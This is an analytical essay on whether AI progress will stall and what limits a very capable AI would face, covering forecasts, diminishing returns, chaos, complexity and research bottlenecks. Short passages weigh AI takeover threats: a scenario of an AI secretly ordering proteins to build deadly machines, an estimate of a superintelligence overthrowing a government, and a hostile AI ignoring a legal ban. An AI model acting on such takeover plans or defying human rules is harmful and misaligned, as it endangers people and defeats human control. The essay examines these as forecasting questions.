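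Yudkowsky and Soares used the video game Pokémon as their example for memory and planning, and expected the laboratories to find better designs. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Yet in November, Patel still listed quickly mastering an unfamiliar video game as one of the main things people do better than AI.

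This record favours the workaround argument. Researchers overcame the two oldest barriers with methods that hardly anyone was considering when Bar-Hillel and Hut named them, and none of the barriers named since 2022 has stopped progress so far. But Bar-Hillel's barrier lasted more than half a century, and the shortages of text and power persist and have become more expensive.

### Forecasts that expected too little

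Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had been too cautious. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, is the clearest case. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

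AI researchers' forecasts were worse for open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. When Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that this would happen much sooner, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". AI has since solved such a problem, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the results now include the Riemann hypothesis.

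Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may be too high, though he says a lower result would still be within his range of uncertainty. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

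Todd gives two reasons for the forecasting errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether this would last, so they often predicted a pace between the old and new rates. They also misread early scores. If performance rises along the curve Todd describes, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so rapid progress can be easy to miss while scores are very low.

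AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracking site, gives the opposite impression. By September it had listed five well-known predictions as settled, and only one had come true. The misses included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site chooses the most publicized predictions, while Todd's forecasts were mostly about test scores and revenue. Both results could be right if AI is doing better than expected on things that are easy to measure and worse on replacing whole occupations. Todd suggests a rough correction for company leaders' forecasts, which is to read "six months" as six to eighteen.

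Before those eighteen months of underestimates, predictions of AI progress had been too optimistic for several decades. In 1965 Simon thought machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the intelligence of an average human within three to eight years.

### Goals that researchers haven't fully met

Full reliability is one of the goals that neural networks have not reached after a decade or more of work. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows accuracy on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, rising from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, compared with 72.35% for people. That is fast progress, but small error rates add up over long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, it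 has to get 99.99% of the steps right, or notice and fix its own mistakes. Driverless taxis show that engineers can achieve something like this in a limited setting.

In 2013 researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mistake one object for another. By 2024, on a standard set of small pictures, a network with the best defence still correctly identified only about 74% of the altered images, compared with more than 90% of the originals. AI changes quickly, so that two-year-old figure may be out of date, but it followed a decade of attempts to fix the problem.

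Models also need far more examples than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, whereas Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much text. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also learn from seeing and touching things, and the model learned far more facts than any child. Once trained, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, but this doesn't work well for some tasks, such as playing unfamiliar video games.

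Daniel Kokotajlo, who suggested Moon landings and fusion to Linch in 2021, expects this limitation to "melt away" once AI automates AI research. He said so in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November discussion with Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil that Patel hosted. This workaround argument depends on a technology nobody has finished building, as does the proposal to make gold in fusion plants, although AI research is much closer to being automated than fusion is to supplying the grid.

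Household robots are the least advanced of the four. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than twenty years, but no general housework robot has become practical. Erdil expects AI to be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. The data barrier is much more serious here, because the web has no collection of hand movements comparable to its trillions of words of text. Mecka AI has people wear sensors while they make coffee or repair appliances, so that it can sell recordings of their movements to robot makers.

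All four goals are censored cases. Researchers have made real progress on each, and none shows that scaling has reached a limit. But they show that success on one kind of task can come many years before success on another that looks easier.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues, without relying on any single barrier, that progress in AI will slow for the same general reasons that progress slows elsewhere. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence first.

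He starts with the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. Predicting such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence, and rapid growth in the past isn't enough. A famous 1960 model of world population fitted the past well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, whereas the actual population is a little over eight billion.

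Thorstad then compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. If AI replaces human researchers, it will still be left with the harder discoveries.

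Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI makes nine-tenths of a research process infinitely fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Somebody still has to mine materials, build factories and generate power. Physics also limits how far transistors can shrink, and their smallest parts are now only about ten atoms across. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

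Together these are strong reasons to doubt an unlimited intelligence explosion, but weaker reasons to expect a slowdown soon. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not matter much for progress only slightly beyond current knowledge.

Diminishing returns also don't always mean slower growth. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research it can do, and that each new doubling takes r times as much research as the one before. The time each doubling takes is then multiplied by

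r / 2

Progress speeds up if r is below 2 and slows down if it is above 2. For chips, productivity fell eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, which gives an r of only 1.15. Progress in chips, Thorstad's leading example, could therefore speed up if AI could do all the work, including building and running the factories. AI can't do that yet, so bottlenecks are the more serious objection.

The evidence from games is also less damaging than it looks. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR provided one in 2025, when it found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of those tasks involved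 software, though, so this is a poor measure of general intelligence.

### Closer to solar cells or to fusion?

The factors that separated late arrivals from failures mostly favour AI, with two exceptions.

| Factor | Solar cells | AI | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for an informative trial | Weeks | Hours or days for a small model, months for a large one | Years or decades for a large machine |
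| Identical units | Billions of cells | Millions of chips, and software that costs almost nothing to copy | A handful of machines |
| Cost of the most advanced attempt | Modest | Rising fast | Rising |
| Barriers shared by most routes | Few | Chips, electricity and money | Neutron damage, tritium and heat |
| Main rival | Fossil fuels | Human workers | Solar power with batteries |
| Buyers for an early version | Satellites and calculators | Office workers and programmers | Almost none |

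AI looks most like solar power in how cheaply people can experiment with it. Patel's comparison of seven years of data and designs cost somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000. Developers can also change a model's training data or tools without redesigning everything else. The price of running a model as good as the 2022 version of ChatGPT fell about 280-fold in two years, faster than the price of solar panels ever fell. AI competes mainly with human labor, and wages don't fall by 10% a year, so the price AI has to beat barely changes.

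The most advanced models look more like tokamaks, because a small experiment may not reveal what happens at full size and each full-size attempt costs more than the last. Estimates from 2024 suggest that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $100 million in 2023 to about $8 billion in 2028 and $630 billion in 2033. Total AI investment in the United States was $286 billion in 2025. Developers therefore can't sustain that growth for a decade unless AI earns far more than it does now, and the AI100 panel found that it "is not yet paying its way".

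The comparison with fusion is imperfect. A training run takes months, whereas ITER will have taken decades. AI developers also earn revenue from each new model while they build the next, but fusion developers cannot sell power until a tokamak works.

The other exception is when the workarounds share a barrier. Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and longer reasoning get around the shortage of text in different ways, but all of them use more computing power, so the constraint has shifted from data to chips, electricity and money. Almost all the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on ASML's EUV machines, so a war or an export ban could set back all three approaches at once.

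A less obvious shared barrier is feedback. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work of building a general AI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat on. Patel replies that some tests suit any AI design, such as how fast an AI masters a new game, and that past breakthroughs spread well beyond the task they were made for. For instance, engineers invented the transformer for translation, and it is now the design behind today's language models. Patel's reply is a good answer for AI research itself, but it is less convincing for the work he admits AI still can't do, such as editing his videos.

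AI's many customers help pay for research, but they also make its goal easy to redefine. Supporters can count a success at programming as evidence about jobs in general, while sceptics can describe each solved problem as one that never required intelligence.

### Progress, pace and level

The claim that AI progress will not stall can mean that progress will continue, that it will continue at its present speed, or that it will reach a particular level. People often present evidence for the first as if it supported all three.

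Continued progress is very likely. Even if no one ever trained a larger model, developers could improve data, training methods and tools, and the AI100 panel expects them to. Only a sudden, shared barrier, such as a war over Taiwan or an effective ban, seems capable of stopping progress within a few years.

The present pace is much less secure, because it has depended on rapidly growing spending. AI could make up for slower spending by taking over some of the research, as Amodei expects, or bottlenecks could prevent that. A slowdown would matter, but perhaps less than the word "stall" suggests. In April 2026 AI could complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is nearly six doublings away. If task length doubles every four months, AI will reach month-long tasks in early 2028. If it doubles every eight months, that will take until early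 2030. With a fourfold slowdown, to one doubling every sixteen months, it will take until early 2034, about six years later than at the four-month rate.

Whether AI will reach a given level of ability depends on the level, since a machine that can do a month of programming may still be unable to tidy a kitchen. Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will set off a runaway improvement in its own software within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this runaway improvement above 50%. In an interview, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

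These forecasts differ by more than a decade, but none of the three men expects a stall. Erdil mainly doubts whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. That depends on whether r stays below 2 once the bottlenecks are included, which nobody has yet measured for AI research as a whole.

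## Claims about what a very capable AI could not do

An AI that was better than people at every kind of thinking might still fail at some things, because it couldn't see far enough ahead, finish a calculation in time or speed up an experiment that takes ten years. The usual reply is that the AI would find another way. People have argued about one example, a pinball table, in unusual detail.

### Twelve bounces

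In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers three round disks arranged in a triangle near the top of a pinball table. The player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. To make prediction easier, Heninger leaves out friction, slope and the bumpers that kick the ball.

Suppose the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk of radius R by a distance b. The ball then hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. An error of db in the aim changes θ by db / (R cos θ) and changes the direction of the rebound by twice as much. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk, so it arrives with an error of at least

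(2L / R) × db

If the disks have a radius of 2 centimetres and a gap of 5 centimetres between them, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, which is enough to miss a disk completely.

Better equipment extends the prediction very little. Someone who can aim to within a hundredth of a millimetre can predict about five bounces, and aiming 100,000 times more accurately, to within the width of an atom, adds only seven more. Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit in principle, which is a bit too strict. By a rough calculation, quantum mechanics would allow an 80-gram ball's starting position to be set about ten million times more precisely than that, but this would add only ten more bounces.

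Heninger's essay also contains the best reply to it. Professional players avoid the disks by catching the ball on the flippers and shooting it up ramps that score well and bring it back. Critics, including Gwern, add that people can often control what they can't predict. If a machine could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction, however long the game went on.

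Heninger has shown that no intelligence can launch a pinball and know where it will be thirty bounces later. The reply is that a player can still get a high score without predicting this. Heninger goes too far in concluding that nobody can plan to do consistently well at something they can't predict, since professional pinball players do.

Control isn't always possible, though, because it requires measuring the system and pushing it hard enough before the errors grow. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, quotes a line usually credited to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." The line comes from a summary of a lecture on weather prediction that he gave around 1950. Since then, computing power has grown exponentially, but the range of useful weather forecasts has grown by only about a day per decade, and nobody can yet steer a storm.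 Someone planning a wedding three months ahead can't find out whether it will rain that day, but they can hire a tent in case it does.

### Calculations that would take too long

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a faster computer hardly helps. In the travelling salesman problem, a driver wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion trips, and one more city multiplies that number by twenty. The problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe no method can solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

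The writer Ramez Naam and others have cited problems like this to argue that AI will not transform the world suddenly. In Gwern's summary of the argument, most useful tasks are this hard, so even the best problem-solver can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals. It therefore gains only slightly more, and its effect on the world is small.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step. The proofs of hardness mostly concern exact answers in the worst possible case, and Gwern lists seven ways to avoid needing those:

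1. The proof may be wrong, rest on an unproved assumption or not apply to quantum computers.
2. A method that makes random choices may be faster, if an occasional wrong answer is acceptable.
3. Typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones.
4. A method designed for one kind of data can beat a general one.
5. An answer close to the best may be good enough.
6. People can change the problem, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow.
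7. An AI can work on different problems, including some that no human would attempt.

These methods work well on the travelling salesman problem. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 locations, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

Accepting a nearly optimal answer changes the goal slightly. That makes no difference to a delivery company, but it matters a lot to a code-breaker, because a key that is 99.9% correct is useless. However, a code-breaker's real goal is to read the message. Gwern points to documents that Edward Snowden leaked about the NSA, an American intelligence agency. They describe the NSA planting bugs in computers it had intercepted in the post and exploiting software faults, so it often didn't need to break the cipher.

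A small advantage can also bring a large reward. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating 476 points higher than Magnus Carlsen's peak. With that lead, it would score about 94% of the points in single games and almost certainly win a five-game match. Chess is computationally very hard for both, but the program only has to play better than Carlsen to win.

Physics has stronger examples of hard calculations. The behaviour of electrons in a solid follows from an equation that physicists have known for a century. But every electron affects every other, so an exact description has to cover every combination of their positions. On a grid with ten points in each of three dimensions, each electron multiplies the size of the description by 1,000. Describing the 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt would therefore take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.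 With a million times more memory, a computer could store the description for only two more electrons.

Physicists avoid this by using approximations, but even those can be slow. If a quick method takes one minute for 100 electrons and its running time grows with the cube of their number, it will take about two years for 10,000. A more accurate method, whose running time grows with the fourth power, might take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000. Even the more accurate method can be wrong by around 10% about a basic property of a simple material. Better approximations probably exist, and AI may find some of them, but nobody can say in advance how good they will be.

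When a calculation is too hard, people can make the material and measure it instead, which replaces computing time with laboratory time. This matters for a disaster scenario Yudkowsky has described, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and gets back proteins that build tiny, deadly machines. The scenario is fast and secret only if the designs work on almost the first try. If the AI had to test them, it would need equipment, helpers and months or years of work, and somebody might notice the failures. The AI could still choose a plan that needed less new science, so the computing limits count against this scenario much more than against AI takeover in general.

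### Amodei's five limits

In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, tried to describe what a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could and couldn't do. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He expects five things to hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
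- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, far more computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments are slow to change, sometimes for good reasons.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first. He thinks that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" them, except for physical laws, which are absolute. For example, an AI might design a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

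His main evidence comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

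CRISPR is good evidence that people can miss ideas for a long time. But it is an example picked in hindsight because it succeeded, and we don't know how many other neglected bacterial mechanisms would have turned out to be useless.

Amodei also lists supersonic flight among the working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. But Concorde lost money even on ocean routes, where it was free to fly supersonically, which suggests that other obstacles held supersonic flight back. A very persuasive AI might have got the ban on supersonic flights over land lifted, but it would still have had to deal with wave drag.

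### Near the ceiling already?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. They think relatively few real-world tasks are like chess, where AI can far outperform people. In many others, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit: computation in chess, the nature of the task in writing, and missing knowledge in medical research.

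They also doubt that AI can learn quickly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but their progress took more than two decades because each round had to be safe. Drug trials and economic policies are even harder to learn from, since society won't let anyone run thousands of experiments on people at once.

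Their view leads to two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* likewise argues that computers, however powerful, face severe limits when making predictions in complex settings.

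The forecasting prediction is close to being tested. Scott Alexander's blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best AI forecasters score about 30, professional superforecasters about 35, and the best human team between 40 and 50. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become much better than the best people, and his rough guesses at the ceiling range from 56 to 85. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, an AI at that ceiling would, on average, have given it between 54% and 62%.

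An advantage of that size would make a trader rich and disprove Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But it would still be far from seeing the future, so they could be wrong about the contest and still be right that chance puts a low limit on forecasting accuracy.

The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. The objection is fair, because a slow start can still be followed by a very large effect, as happened with solar panels.

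### When thinking is no longer the bottleneck

Two economic models show how much a limit in one place can matter. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical production, P, and intelligence, I. A simple version of their model gives output as

2PI / (P + I)

If intelligence and the other input both start at 1, output is 1. With the other input held fixed, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82 and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, but output stays below 2 however much intelligence is added. The example given is teaching, where AI can improve the lesson materials but somebody still has to run the classroom.

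The result depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical things. In a version of the model where it can do so fairly easily, a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises output about thirtyfold, and output has no ceiling. Video calls are a partial example, since they replaced some business trips but not most other travel.

Jones applies similar reasoning to research. In Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a project consists of many tasks, and the weakest ones hold back the rest. With bottlenecks of the strength that Jones considers typical, the greatest possible increase in the rate of progress is

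1 / u²

where u is the share of today's research budget spent on tasks that AI can't improve. The square appears because AI helps in two ways. The tasks it does no longer slow the project down, and the money they used to cost can go to the tasks that remain.

| Share of spending that AI can't improve | Greatest possible speed-up, even with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.25 times |
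| Half | 4 times |
| One-third | 9 times |
| One-sixth | 36 times |
| One-fifteenth | 225 times |

Salaries make up about two-thirds of research spending, so if AI perfected everything that machines already do but replaced no researchers, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If it replaced all the researchers but couldn't improve things like buildings and telescopes, which account for half of the other spending, research would go at most 36 times as fast. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

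The estimate of how strong bottlenecks are comes from variation in human research teams, so it may not carry over to AI. More importantly, both models take the amount of physical work as given. Amodei claims that AI will reduce that work, by finding experiments that require less of it or by doing without them, which would lower u in the formula. Jones shows what follows from a given u, but the formula can't show how fast u would fall.

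The economist Noah Smith offers another reason for optimism in Noahpinion. AI learned to use the patterns of language, which are too complicated for anyone to write down as simple rules, and Smith suggests that plasmas and turbulent air may have similar patterns. If so, some systems that people call chaotic would be complicated rather than chaotic. That wouldn't help with the pinball, whose rules are already simple and fully known.

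### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics had many long-stuck problems, and AI has made great progress on them. In May 2025, its results on open problems were still modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried the AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36.

In July 2026 AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which is 87 years old according to Noahpinion. The conjecture was that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be reversed by another polynomial formula. Roytburg (2026) described it as "yet another century-old problem" that AI had solved, in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

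A larger result followed in September, when OpenAI's model proved that, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite, as Quanta Magazine explains. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second Millennium Prize problem anyone had solved. In October, AI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus.

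The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is that certain numbers, called zeros, all lie on one line. It had been open since 1859 when Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove it and failed. Claude did raise the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". In November, AI proved the hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

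These results show that a century of failure by the best human minds does not mean a problem is beyond AI. They are less informative about problems that need more than thought, because a mathematician can test an idea without building anything, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof. A proof about fluids does not extend the range of weather forecasts.

AI has helped in laboratories too, but the results are harder to compare. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals, and other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Making a crystal is only an early step toward a useful product. An automated laboratory in California reported making dozens of new materials that year, but critics argued that it had misidentified many of them and that others were already known.

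Control of fusion plasmas is closer to the pinball dispute. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a neural network in a simulator that then controlled the magnets of a real tokamak. In 2024 researchers working with an American tokamak used AI to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. Neither system had to predict the whole experiment, because it could keep correcting the plasma. These successes in plasma control don't solve the separate problems of breeding tritium and protecting the reactor wall.

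None of these advances has yet produced a practical technology that people had wanted for decades. No AI-designed drug had won full approval by October either, but trials take so long that this is weak evidence about current models. A new material may also need a new factory. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* reports that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months to complete on average.

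### Which limits last

The historical cases suggest that some limits would hold against a very capable AI for much longer than others.

| Kind of limit | Past example | How long it held | What greater intelligence could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing idea | The hidden pocket in KRAS | About 30 years | Nearly everything |
| Slow trials | Drugs that block CETP | 11 years and four large trials | The number of trials more than the length of each |
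| A cost set by physics | Supersonic airliners | More than 50 years so far | Part of the cost |
| Human refusal | The American ban on supersonic flight over land | 53 years so far | The arguments, though not necessarily the decision |
| Chaos | Detailed weather forecasts months ahead | Probably permanent | The need for a forecast |
| A law of nature | Making gold by chemistry | Permanent | The route |

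The least credible reason to think that AI will fail at a problem is that nobody has yet had the right idea. In 1997 chemists found a molecule that bound weakly in the KRAS pocket, but nobody recognised the pocket for another sixteen years. A million tireless researchers might have recognised it within months. The mathematical results of 2026 provide some evidence for this view.

Slow trials are a more serious limit. An AI that had found the genetic evidence against raising HDL cholesterol in 2006, instead of 2012, could have saved developers years of work on CETP inhibitors. For lipoprotein(a), however, the genetic evidence was encouraging, so better reasoning might not have predicted that pelacarsen would fail. Only a large trial showed that it didn't help.

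Suppose a treatment needs five two-year trials in a row, with a year of analysis and planning after each, for a total of fifteen years. An AI that did the analysis and planning instantly would cut that to ten years, and one that also chose trials well enough to need only two would cut it to four. To get much below four years, the AI would have to find an early sign that reliably shows whether patients will benefit, and researchers would first need to check that sign against real outcomes. This kind of limit could therefore last for years after AI had surpassed every human biologist, and for a decade or more if the disease develops slowly.

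Costs set by physics could last even longer. An AI might design a much better supersonic airliner, but it would also improve ordinary airliners. The duration of human refusal is the hardest to predict, because a government can lift a ban in a week or keep it for half a century. A hostile AI might also ignore the ban.

Chaos and the laws of nature are the only limits likely to hold however capable AI becomes, and they usually rule out a particular method rather than everything people wanted from it. Someone who cites either limit to argue that AI could not do something still has to show that no other method would serve the same goal. Anyone who replies that AI would find another method should say what it might be and how long it would take to test.
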